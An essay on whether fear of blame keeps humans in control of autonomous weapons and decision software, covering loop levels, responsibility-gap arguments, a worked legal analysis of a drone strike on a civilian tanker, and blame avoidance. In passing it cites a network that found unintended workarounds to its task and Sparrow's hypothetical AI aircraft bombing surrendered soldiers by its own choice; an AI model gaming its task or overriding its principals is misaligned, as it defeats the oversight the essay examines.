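# Does accountability pressure keep humans in control of autonomous systems?

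## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Accountability pressure is the effect on a decision-maker of expecting legal, disciplinary, financial or political blame if something goes wrong. Surgeons and officers who order air strikes work under it, but software does not, because it cannot be imprisoned and has no savings or career to lose. Many people therefore expect this pressure to limit how far armed forces, hospitals and companies will hand serious decisions to machines. They reason that a machine will eventually kill or injure the wrong person, that courts, parliaments and the public will then look for someone to hold responsible, and that an institution that foresees this will keep a human in the decision.

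The expectation extends beyond war to software. Software architects in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) agreed that a human must always be accountable for what an AI-managed system does. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), people who release software built by AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision) should choose more carefully if they know they will be questioned later.

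The claim that accountability pressure keeps humans in control is causal. For it to hold, somebody has to expect blame, that person has to have a say in how much the machine does, and adding a human has to lower the blame that person expects. Any of these conditions can fail. Whether humans ought to stay in control is a separate question. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, notes that many people consider weapons that select human targets on their own illegal and unethical, because only humans can bear legal responsibility. They may be right, and the pressure may still fail to keep humans in control. Hoover adds that armed forces and manufacturers kept adding autonomy while the legal debate continued.

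### Kinds of accountability

Criminal accountability falls on individuals. A soldier who deliberately shoots civilians can go to prison. A commander can too, under the rule of command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) ties this rule to victims' right to a remedy and warns that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility by dividing up the decision. Commanders can be at legal risk even if they intend no harm. According to a post from the Moritz College of Law (2024), a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon without understanding whether it will behave predictably could breach international law.

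Disciplinary accountability comes from an employer, an armed service or a professional body, and can mean losing a promotion or a licence. Operators, pilots and doctors have the most to fear from it. The penalty can also be very light. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) gives the example of a soldier who gets a stern talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians.

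Under civil accountability, victims sue, and manufacturers, hospitals, employers and their insurers pay compensation. It is the easiest kind of accountability to transfer. In a liability transfer, a law, contract or insurance policy shifts the cost of a machine's errors from its user or operator to another party.

Under state responsibility, a country as a whole owes reparation when its forces break international law. Ministries and treasuries worry about this more than the officer operating the system does, and states rarely accept it voluntarily, according to The Jerusalem Post. Political accountability doesn't require a court, and a minister, general or chief executive can lose office even over a lawful strike.

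A defence minister and a drone operator may want different things from the same machine. Some theorists fear that a sufficiently autonomous machine will create an accountability gap, in which it causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly or lawfully be held responsible for it.

### From finding a target to striking it

The decision to strike is made up of several decisions. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century the Air Force would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were later added. The steps now appear in the US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018).

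A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they can watch and stop it, and out of the loop if they do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies these labels to whole weapons, based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The labels can also apply to each step separately. Suppose a drone is searching for a truck-mounted missile launcher.

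| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | An analyst watches the video and picks out the truck | Software flags the truck; an analyst can dismiss the flag | Software flags the truck and nobody looks |
| Fix | An analyst confirms what it is and where | Software identifies and locates it; an analyst can correct the result | Software identifies and locates it alone |
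| Track | An operator steers the camera | Software follows the truck; an operator can take over | Software follows the truck unwatched |
| Target | A commander checks for civilians and approves an attack | Software schedules an attack; a commander can cancel it | Software matches the truck to a stored profile and schedules an attack |
| Engage | An operator fires | The drone attacks unless an operator stops it | The drone attacks and nobody can call it back |
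| Assess | An analyst judges the damage | Software reports the damage; an analyst can overrule it | Software judges the damage and orders any second strike |

An armed force can choose a different column for each step. A commander may have to approve an attack after software has done all the finding and fixing. If the software has mistaken a milk tanker for a launcher, the commander's screen shows a launcher. Holland Michel describes how such errors lead from a faulty detection to a faulty judgment of military value and then to a strike, and argues that it would be unreasonable to blame the person at the end if the people along the way could not have detected the error.

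An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that because sensor readings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The technology can be simple, and the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or choices and leaves the formal decision to a person.

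*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems also shape the planning and target lists beforehand. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person acts on it.

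How much protection this gives depends on the person. Holland Michel imagines a drone that identifies objects of interest and proposes a plan for shooting at them, leaving the human only to approve or refuse. Formally, this is still decision support. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande instead want the Pentagon to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can do so without further intervention by an operator. The disagreement over definitions matters because an army that wants to be seen keeping humans in charge could buy decision-support software instead of autonomous weapons and change little about who or what picks the targets.

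### A real decision, a signature or nobody

There are three outcomes to distinguish. One is a real human decision, in which a person could have said no and was in a position to know when to. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that it might be legitimate to hold that person responsible if they had power, information, judgment and time. They also cite European data-protection guidance that distinguishes meaningful oversight from a "token gesture" and calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Many states and campaigners urge a similar standard for weapons, called meaningful human control, but the US government opposes the phrase. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that many existing precision-guided weapons would not meet the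 standard.

Nominal approval is a sign-off from somebody who lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. It can arise without bad faith. Approving every decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can have the same effect on a reviewer who does have time. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, also see less innocent cases, and liken loose talk of a human in the loop to greenwashing. They would ask what effect the human has in any such system and whether there is evidence of it.

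A real decision and a nominal one can look identical to an observer. An approver who never refuses may have stopped reading, or may be working with a machine that is rarely wrong. Cases where the machine is wrong best distinguish the two.

When there is no human in the loop, the machine picks the particular target and nobody approves the attack or can stop it, but somebody still chose to use the weapon. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target and cannot be overruled after launch. A commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired, so in his view an accountable human made the decision. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), writes that the war in Ukraine has left the requirement of human approval for every lethal attack "effectively dead", while commanders remain responsible for their operations. If Carey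 is right, the claim has a gap, because someone can be required to answer for a strike without anyone being required to choose its target.

Similarly, a human who is present may answer for a decision without making it. An institution that mainly wants somebody to blame needs only that person's signature. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a system he or she barely controlled. Accountability pressure could therefore lead humans to make real decisions or turn them into crumple zones, and counting the humans in the loop would not distinguish the two.

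### Other reasons to keep a human

Even if an army keeps a person who really decides, fear of blame may not be the reason. Crootof and colleagues list many jobs a human in the loop might do, including catching errors, taking over when the system breaks down, explaining the result to the people it affects, and slowing things down. They suspect that many humans are there only to show that something has been done. Sometimes the motive is to avoid paperwork. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff of a dangerous reaction to infection, its team worked with regulators to make sure the software qualified as decision support for clinicians. Software that does not qualify can face a costly approval process.

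The absence of a human does not refute the claim either, if a person could not have controlled the system anyway. Trading algorithms, for example, act in millionths of a second, which is too fast for people to keep up however much they fear being blamed.

The most obvious rival explanation for keeping humans in control of weapons is that the machines are not good enough. Interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) show how this reason differs from a legal one. A participant speaking about the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In a defence-surveillance case, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, which ruled out having humans merely supervise, however capable the technology became.

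Fear of hitting one's own side is a separate motive for keeping humans in control. Carey points out that an attack drone may cross an inhabited village and a friendly platoon's position in a single flight. An army that cared nothing for the villagers would still have reason to keep a human in control near the platoon. If this is the main worry, we would expect armies to restrict autonomy more around friendly troops than where only foreign civilians are at risk.

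Commanders may also want control for its own sake. They send people into danger expecting subordinates to obey, and the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* treats that relationship as a separate reason for humans to be able to retake control. An officer with this attitude would dislike an unpredictable weapon even if no court or journalist would ever hear of its mistakes.

Service culture is harder to define. Horowitz reports that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed that US policy prohibited autonomous weapons, and that senior leaders still speak of a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. Such habits and mistaken beliefs can delay a weapon for years. They are partly tied to blame, though, because an official who wrongly thinks a weapon is forbidden may also fear the penalty for fielding it.

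Cost can favour either keeping humans or removing them. Autonomy is expensive to develop and test for messy surroundings, and Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest cases, so a human crew may be cheaper for now. But where labour and rescue are the larger expense, cost is a reason to remove humans. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian attack by one small piloted drone, and they note that the rescue of a two-person US crew shot down over Iran in April 2026 involved 155 aircraft.

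### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The reasons that officials give are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the weakest. A stated aim of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, in a passage reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". An official who feared an inquiry might well write the same sentence as one who was concerned about reliability. Some statements also seem inconsistent. For example, Carey cites a British armed forces minister who argued that there must be a human in the loop and that it must be possible to take the human out when required.

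One way to test the claim is to compare the same machine under different policies. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Since the drone could run without an operator, the human is there by choice. It is less clear who made that choice and why, and Just Security adds that such policies often derive from remaining technical limits.

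A stronger test is whether humans stay in the loop as machines improve. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that safety is the main reason people give for wanting a human in the loop, and that if a weapon works better alone, safety will hardly justify keeping one. If the human stays anyway, the machine's unreliability cannot be the only reason. Accountability could be another, because even a very good machine sometimes errs. Holland Michel observes that a technology can make unintended harm rarer and also make it less likely that anyone answers for the harm that still occurs.

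Scandals are useful but ambiguous evidence. After a wrongful strike, an institution learns both that the machine fails and that failure brings blame, so either could explain why it then tightens its rules. The content of the new rules may help show which. Better sensors and longer review times suggest a worry about errors, whereas an extra signature with no extra time to read suggests a worry about blame. Comparing a failure that became public with a similar one that stayed secret would be a better test, but outsiders seldom learn of the secret one.

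The clearest test is a case where liability shifts but the machine stays the same. If a manufacturer agrees to pay for errors and its customers then dismiss their human reviewers, neither unreliability nor habit explains the change. One of the software architects in the focus group saw a choice between having the AI supplier compensate for the damage and having the user employ enough staff to oversee the system properly. However, a manufacturer is more likely to accept liability once it trusts its product, so the machine may improve at the same time as liability shifts. The test also applies only to civil liability. A general's prison sentence cannot be passed to an insurer, so for weapons much more depends on whether anyone expects such a sentence.

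## Arguments over whether machines leave no one to blame

The idea of an accountability gap began in philosophy as a worry about fairness. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the widely accepted principle that we can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. Control here means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Ordinary machines fit this principle well. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

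Blame is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift system in an office tower that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and missing a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually come close to the best possible waiting times. But the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors on the way, and the manufacturer cannot know which ones.

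Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, moves the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction. The AI had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. Put together, the two papers give the following argument:

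1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Programmers cannot foresee or control everything that a learning weapon will do, so it is unfair to blame them for its unlawful killings unless they were careless.
3. The commander who launches the weapon does not choose its targets, so it is unfair to blame the commander either.
4. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the weapon.
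5. Some unlawful killings by such weapons will therefore leave no one to blame.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias stops at step 5 and asks for changes in moral practice and legislation to deal with the gap. The last two steps come from Sparrow.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we stop blaming for what their children do once the children have left their care. The more a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, the more we would be punishing the commander for a choice the commander did not make. A gunner who fires a shell accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place, but a shell does not select anything. He thinks the machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant sense would be a moral person, and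 there would be little point in sending it to die in place of a soldier. Step 6 rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow holds that the least we owe the people we kill is that somebody takes responsibility for the decision, and that their relatives are entitled to know who it was and why.

He imagines an unusually capable machine, with something like beliefs and aims of its own, and he accepts that the guided weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind. A drone that matches sensor readings to a stored target profile is closer to those weapons than to the aircraft in his story, so the argument about such a drone has to rest on Matthias's more modest point that nobody can predict everything the software will do.

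### One strike taken through the law

Suppose an army tests a drone that hunts for missile launchers, finds that it very rarely picks the wrong vehicle, and approves it. A commander sends it to search a stretch of farmland, and nobody can call it back. It destroys a milk tanker, killing the driver and two farm workers. Suppose also that the attack was unlawful, because the tanker was a civilian vehicle, and that nobody intended or foresaw it.

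A prosecutor would probably begin with the commander. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) analyzes the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. To prove the war crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor must show that the commander meant to attack civilians and knew they were civilians. Under the statute, people also intend a consequence if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events, but the court's judges have read this as "virtual certainty". Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough, although the earlier tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda accepted it. The commander expected the drone to hit launchers, and so would go free. Some national laws punish recklessness, but McDougall doubts that this would change the result, since a reasonable officer with the same test reports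 might have launched the drone too.

Small changes to the facts would make a conviction likely. If the commander had given the drone unlawful targets, intent would be easy to prove. If the army had discovered that the software attacked vehicles indiscriminately, and an officer had kept using it anyway, McDougall thinks that officer would probably be guilty. An officer who sent the drone into a crowded area knowing that it could not tell fighters from civilians might also be guilty. A programmer who secretly set the drone to kill civilians could face trial for committing the crime through an innocent commander.

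Giving an operator a veto over an autonomous drone would not necessarily mean that someone could be held criminally responsible. McDougall sees no way to prove a guilty state of mind if the operator had only a moment to react and only the drone's own data to rely on. Nominal approval can therefore leave the same gap in criminal law as no approval at all, even if colleagues and newspapers blame the operator.

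*Mind the Gap* (2015), which the campaign group Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the most detailed case that the other legal routes fail too. Command responsibility does not require the commander to have wanted the crime, but it does require a subordinate to have committed one, and a drone cannot commit a crime because it has no state of mind. Even if courts overlooked this, our commander had no warning, could not call the drone back and has no way to punish it. Human Rights Watch adds that the same type of weapon could kill unlawfully several times before anyone had enough warning to have a duty to stop it.

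In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako is more hopeful about this doctrine. He argues that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects could already be liable, without a new treaty. Even if so, this does not help with the milk tanker, where the defect was not foreseeable. McDougall also points out that when a commander has done wrong, prosecutors can usually charge the commander directly, without having to treat the machine as a subordinate.

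The programmers are even harder to convict. A prosecutor who charged them with assisting a war crime would have to show that they meant to assist it. They also probably finished their work before the war began, and there is no main offender for them to have assisted.

The families could sue instead. Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States because it reasons that victims who cannot win in such a litigious country are unlikely to win elsewhere. The US government allows people to sue it for many wrongs, but it excludes claims that concern policy choices, wartime combat activities or events in a foreign country. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the passengers' heirs lost their case against the government because of the combat exception, and the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence system was immune as well. A weapons manufacturer has another defence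 if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a danger it knew about.

Even without these immunities, the families would have to show that the drone was defective. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer that something was wrong with them, because sound brakes do not fail. Human Rights Watch argues that a civilian's death does not support the same inference, since the law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths. This argument is less convincing for the tanker, because the drone targeted it. However, the manufacturer could reply that the army had approved a drone with a small, known error rate and got what it ordered. The families could argue instead that the whole design was unreasonably dangerous, but they would need expensive experts and a safer alternative for comparison, which may not exist.

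That leaves the state, and McDougall sees no special difficulty in holding it responsible, because a state can be responsible for a wrongful act without anyone having intended it. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, agrees that the deploying state arguably remains responsible, since its armed forces act for it whether they use soldiers or machines. Mako is more doubtful and thinks an unpredictable action is hard to attribute to a state when no human directed it. McDougall and Kuwali seem to have the better argument, because an officer of the state, acting on its orders, launched the drone to attack. In practice, though, the families usually can't make a foreign state pay, because courts grant it immunity and the evidence about the software may be secret.

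So Human Rights Watch is largely right about this strike, at least when it comes to prison and American courts. But it overstates the general case. It says a person would be directly guilty only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime, whereas McDougall's examples include officers who merely knew what the weapon would do. Human Rights Watch's chapters on liability also cover only criminal trials and civil suits, not the claim that one state can bring against another.

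### Is an honest mistake by a machine special?

Some lawyers deny that a case like the milk tanker could arise. Charles Dunlap, whom McDougall quotes, argues that deploying a weapon expected to attack "unforeseeably" is itself a punishable breach of duty, so there will always be somebody to punish. McDougall answers that no software test can cover everything and that the law does not require a perfect record from a weapon any more than from a soldier. She mentions a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. It found ways around the task that nobody had told it to use. An army could therefore test a weapon properly and deploy it lawfully, and the weapon could still behave unexpectedly.

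Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that there may be no one to blame but deny that this makes autonomous weapons impermissible. They first address Sparrow's comparison of these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, who led the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted. They argue that it is negligent to give a weapon to someone unfit to use it, and also negligent to give the decision to an unfit machine.

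For machines that are fit for use, Simpson and Müller turn to engineering. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand certain loads and temperatures, and an official checks the work. If a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, people may die without anyone being at fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, one hallucinating patient does not show that anybody did wrong. The company is still responsible, in that it knowingly sold a drug that could do this, but it may not be blameworthy. Simpson and Müller think that weapons should have a tolerance level too, and that what matters morally is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

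This is a strong reply, because bridges and medicines also cause deaths for which no one is to blame, and we do not conclude that it is wrong to build or prescribe them. The difficulty is the word "fairly". People who cross a bridge benefit from it, and patients take a malaria drug to avoid malaria. The tanker driver got nothing from the drone and had no say in how many wrong vehicles were acceptable. Simpson and Müller recognise that risks often fall on people who do not benefit, and they want governments to regulate the weapons for this reason. But the government that sets the tolerance level will often be the one that wants to use the weapon. Their argument shows that a blameless killing can be permissible, but it gives less assurance that armies would choose a tolerance level that the people at risk could reasonably accept.

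Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, concludes in a 2023 article that a gap in responsibility created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if the vehicle turns out to be full of civilians. The same is true of a soldier whose normally reliable missile goes astray. Heller expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

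Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers him directly. She doubts that anyone can make the comparison, partly because there are no good statistics on how often human soldiers get targets wrong. Armies are also combining people and software rather than replacing one with the other, so many errors involve both. For example, an analyst may trust a false match from a system that other people trained on badly labelled images. Above all, Bo rejects the idea that the existing accountability gap is inevitable. Calling a strike a mistake can conceal failures throughout the targeting process, and she expects the law to focus more on people who foresaw a risk or failed to supervise.

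Bo is right that Heller's prediction about accuracy is unproven, but her answer doesn't refute his main point that criminal law already lets honest mistakes go unpunished, whoever or whatever makes them. If anything, she extends it, since on her account a human who relies on software can be part of the same gap in responsibility. Sparrow noticed this in 2007, when he asked whether we could still blame a fighter pilot who fires because a computer has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile.

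### Accepting blame, paying, or doing without

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose closing the responsibility gap through consent, an approach they call a moral gambit (described in Chomanski 2023, *A Moral Bind?*). The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon would accept moral responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including what they could not predict. Because the commander would have known the stakes and agreed to them, this answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming the commander is unfair. To make the agreement real, Taddeo and Blanchard ask for systems that people can interpret, decision-makers who understand them, regular ethics audits and a process for correcting mistakes.

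However, they restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons, so it would not cover the drone that hit the tanker. It is also unclear how freely an officer could agree if refusing might end their career. Accepting moral responsibility places little burden on an officer unless it has consequences, and Chomanski doubts that it would, because armed forces have weak incentives to investigate their own members.

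In "War Torts" (2022), Rebecca Crootof proposes that states compensate civilians for the harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the act was lawful. The tanker driver's family would have a claim without having to find a guilty officer or a defective part, even if a tribunal decided that the strike was a reasonable mistake and so lawful. Human Rights Watch had already rejected no-fault compensation as a substitute for accountability, because it neither condemns anyone nor recognises the victim as someone who has been wronged. The organisation also doubted that many governments would agree to it. The first objection is fair if the aim is punishment, but many victims need money more than a verdict, and at present they often get neither. Getting governments to agree seems harder.

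The philosopher John Danaher questions whether we should always want to close these gaps. In "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which patient gets the last ventilator. Whoever makes such a choice carries guilt and blame for it, however well they choose. Danaher argues that handing some of these choices to machines could reduce that burden, a benefit we should weigh against the costs.

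The argument works best when somebody must choose between options that are about equally bad. Attacking a milk tanker was not a tragic choice, since leaving it alone would have wronged nobody. Some decisions in war are more like Danaher's cases, such as whether to destroy a launcher that is about to fire on a city when families live next door to it. But there the officer gets the relief while the families bear the loss, and they may care a great deal that a person had to struggle with the decision.

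### Which steps survive

Step 4, that nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, has hardly been challenged. McDougall notes that the UN's group of government experts on these weapons agrees that accountability cannot pass to machines, though it agrees on very little else. Step 1 is sound for punishment but too strict for other kinds of responsibility, as the drug company example shows. The steps that excuse the programmer and the commander hold only when both have taken proper care. A commander who does not pick the target still picks the weapon, the place and the time, and can be negligent about any of them.

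A narrower version of step 5 therefore still holds. Under present international criminal law, some unlawful killings will leave no one to punish. Legislators could reduce the number of these cases. McDougall discusses a proposal by Neha Jain to prosecute commanders who authorise a weapon when they should have known of an unjustifiable risk, and one by Geoffrey Corn aimed at the officials who buy and field it. Neither proposal would apply to people who did everything properly. Hin-Yan Liu would go further and make it a crime to bring such weapons onto the battlefield at all. There would then always be someone to punish, but as McDougall says, this amounts to banning the weapons.

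Step 6 is the weakest. Sparrow allows that accidents happen in war and that occasionally no one is to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and a well-tested drone that rarely errs may not be one of them. McDougall also observes that if we had to give up every means of fighting that sometimes kills unlawfully with no one to convict, we would have to ban human soldiers. She thinks states should first decide whether to ban a kind of conduct and only then attach criminal penalties to it, so a gap in criminal law is not itself a reason for a ban.

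Sparrow could still appeal to his point about respect. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, somebody at least decided to kill that person and can explain why, whereas in the drone case no one considered the tanker driver. This objection is serious, but it concerns who should make the decision, and it would apply even if a general agreed to go to prison for every error.

### Why a gap need not deter anyone

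If every step of the argument is sound, armed forces ought not to use these weapons, but they might still use them. Accountability pressure acts on people who expect blame, and in an accountability gap there is nobody to blame. A general who believed in the gap would therefore have one less reason to keep a human in control.

Opponents of the weapons make much the same point. Human Rights Watch warns that if operators and commanders face no consequences, the law cannot deter future crimes. Kuwali thinks an accountability gap weakens the incentive to comply with the law, and Mako thinks it may encourage unwise use of the weapons. All three want binding international rules, which would be less urgent if fear of blame were already restraining armies.

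The philosophers who described the gap did not expect it to stop people from using autonomous machines. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic because too many useful tasks depend on them. Sparrow contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme for a largely robotic force, who quickly insisted that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow thought this would avoid the problem only in the short to medium term. He argued that combat was becoming too fast for human decisions, that an enemy could jam the link to the operator, and that once one country had removed the human, others would have a powerful incentive to follow.

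A responsibility gap could still restrain armies indirectly. Voters or legislators who found the gap intolerable might punish a minister for allowing it. Commanders might also fear that a court or an inquiry would ignore the philosophers' reasoning and pick a scapegoat. The prospect of unfair blame could then restrain them even if they accepted Sparrow's argument that they would not deserve it.

Chomanski thinks that if armed forces really did enforce blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does, officers might leave it unused even where it would save lives. He compares this to the situation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which attracts more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the FDA was ready to recommend approving the first genetically engineered insulin after four months, although the average review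 took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, worried about how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday, then got the supervisor's boss to sign instead.

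## How blame could keep humans in or push them out

The FDA supervisor who refused to sign believed in the insulin but thought delay was safer for the person signing. Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that most politicians think this way. Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, which Weaver calls negativity bias, so politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. They keep awkward subjects off the agenda, look for scapegoats and shift responsibility to others. They will even give up discretion that could have won them credit.

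Handing a decision to a machine is one way to give up discretion. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why the US Congress sets up agencies to regulate when it could write a law and let the courts enforce it. One possible answer was that legislators avoid the political damage of regulating directly. Scholars often pointed instead to the complexity of modern problems and the shortage of time, but Fiorina thought these were largely rationalisations, because politicians who have an incentive to master a complex subject find the time. Officials who say that decisions now come too fast for people deserve some of the same suspicion. They will sometimes be right, though, because a ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't make more time to decide, as a legislator can with a tax bill.

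Trying to avoid blame can lead managers either to keep a human involved or to let software decide. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, finds blame avoidance in spin, in how organisations divide work, and in their standard routines. A manager can divide the work so that a junior employee signs off on the software's output. A manager who lets the software decide can say that everyone followed the routine. Both managers act before anything has gone wrong, which Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) call anticipatory blame avoidance, as opposed to the reactive kind that follows a failure.

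### The human who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can do the reverse and protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. Her argument builds on an earlier study of aircraft autopilots.

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes how courts mostly left responsibility for crashes with pilots and airlines, even as autopilots took over more of the flying. Lawrence Sperry's first autopilot flew successfully in 1913, and three years later a newspaper claimed in a headline that a similar device "makes airships foolproof". In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while the crew played cards and read books. In one court case, a small plane had crashed in the turbulence behind a jet,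 and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot. In another, the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched the autopilot off by accident because the switch had no guard, but the manufacturer won because its manual had warned about the switch. Manufacturers can lose if there is physical evidence of a defect, but a crash usually destroys that evidence.

Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. Official guidance on certifying autopilots for small aircraft gives a pilot who notices a malfunction three seconds to start correcting it during cruise and one second during approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

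Air France Flight 447 shows that a formal right to take over may be of little use. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

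The pilots made the fatal mistake and had enough height to recover, so they could have prevented the crash. But Elish argues that the autopilot had met its certification standard by handing over control. Under that standard, the pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that those overdoses became public only after months of inquiry, that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the machine had not worked as its designers intended. She expects moral crumple zones after sudden, public accidents. In her two main cases, Flight 447 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators could also see that something was wrong, and the automation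 had worked as designed.

This history shows who took the blame after accidents, but it doesn't show that airlines kept pilots in order to blame them. Airlines still needed pilots to fly when the automation disengaged. But Elish and Hwang observe that pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot, and an employer who knows this has a second reason to keep a pilot, which is to have someone to blame.

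### Decisions that nobody owns

The writer Cory Doctorow raises the same worry about medicine. If AI misses a tumour on a scan, the hospital can blame the radiologist who signed the diagnosis. *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026) reports that Doctorow calls such a person an "accountability sink".

Doctorow's radiologist is the wrong person to blame, but the economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, uses "accountability sink" for almost the opposite arrangement, in which there is no one to blame. In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, he defines the sink as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". A passage from his book, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, adds that the sink must keep affected people's complaints from changing how the system works.

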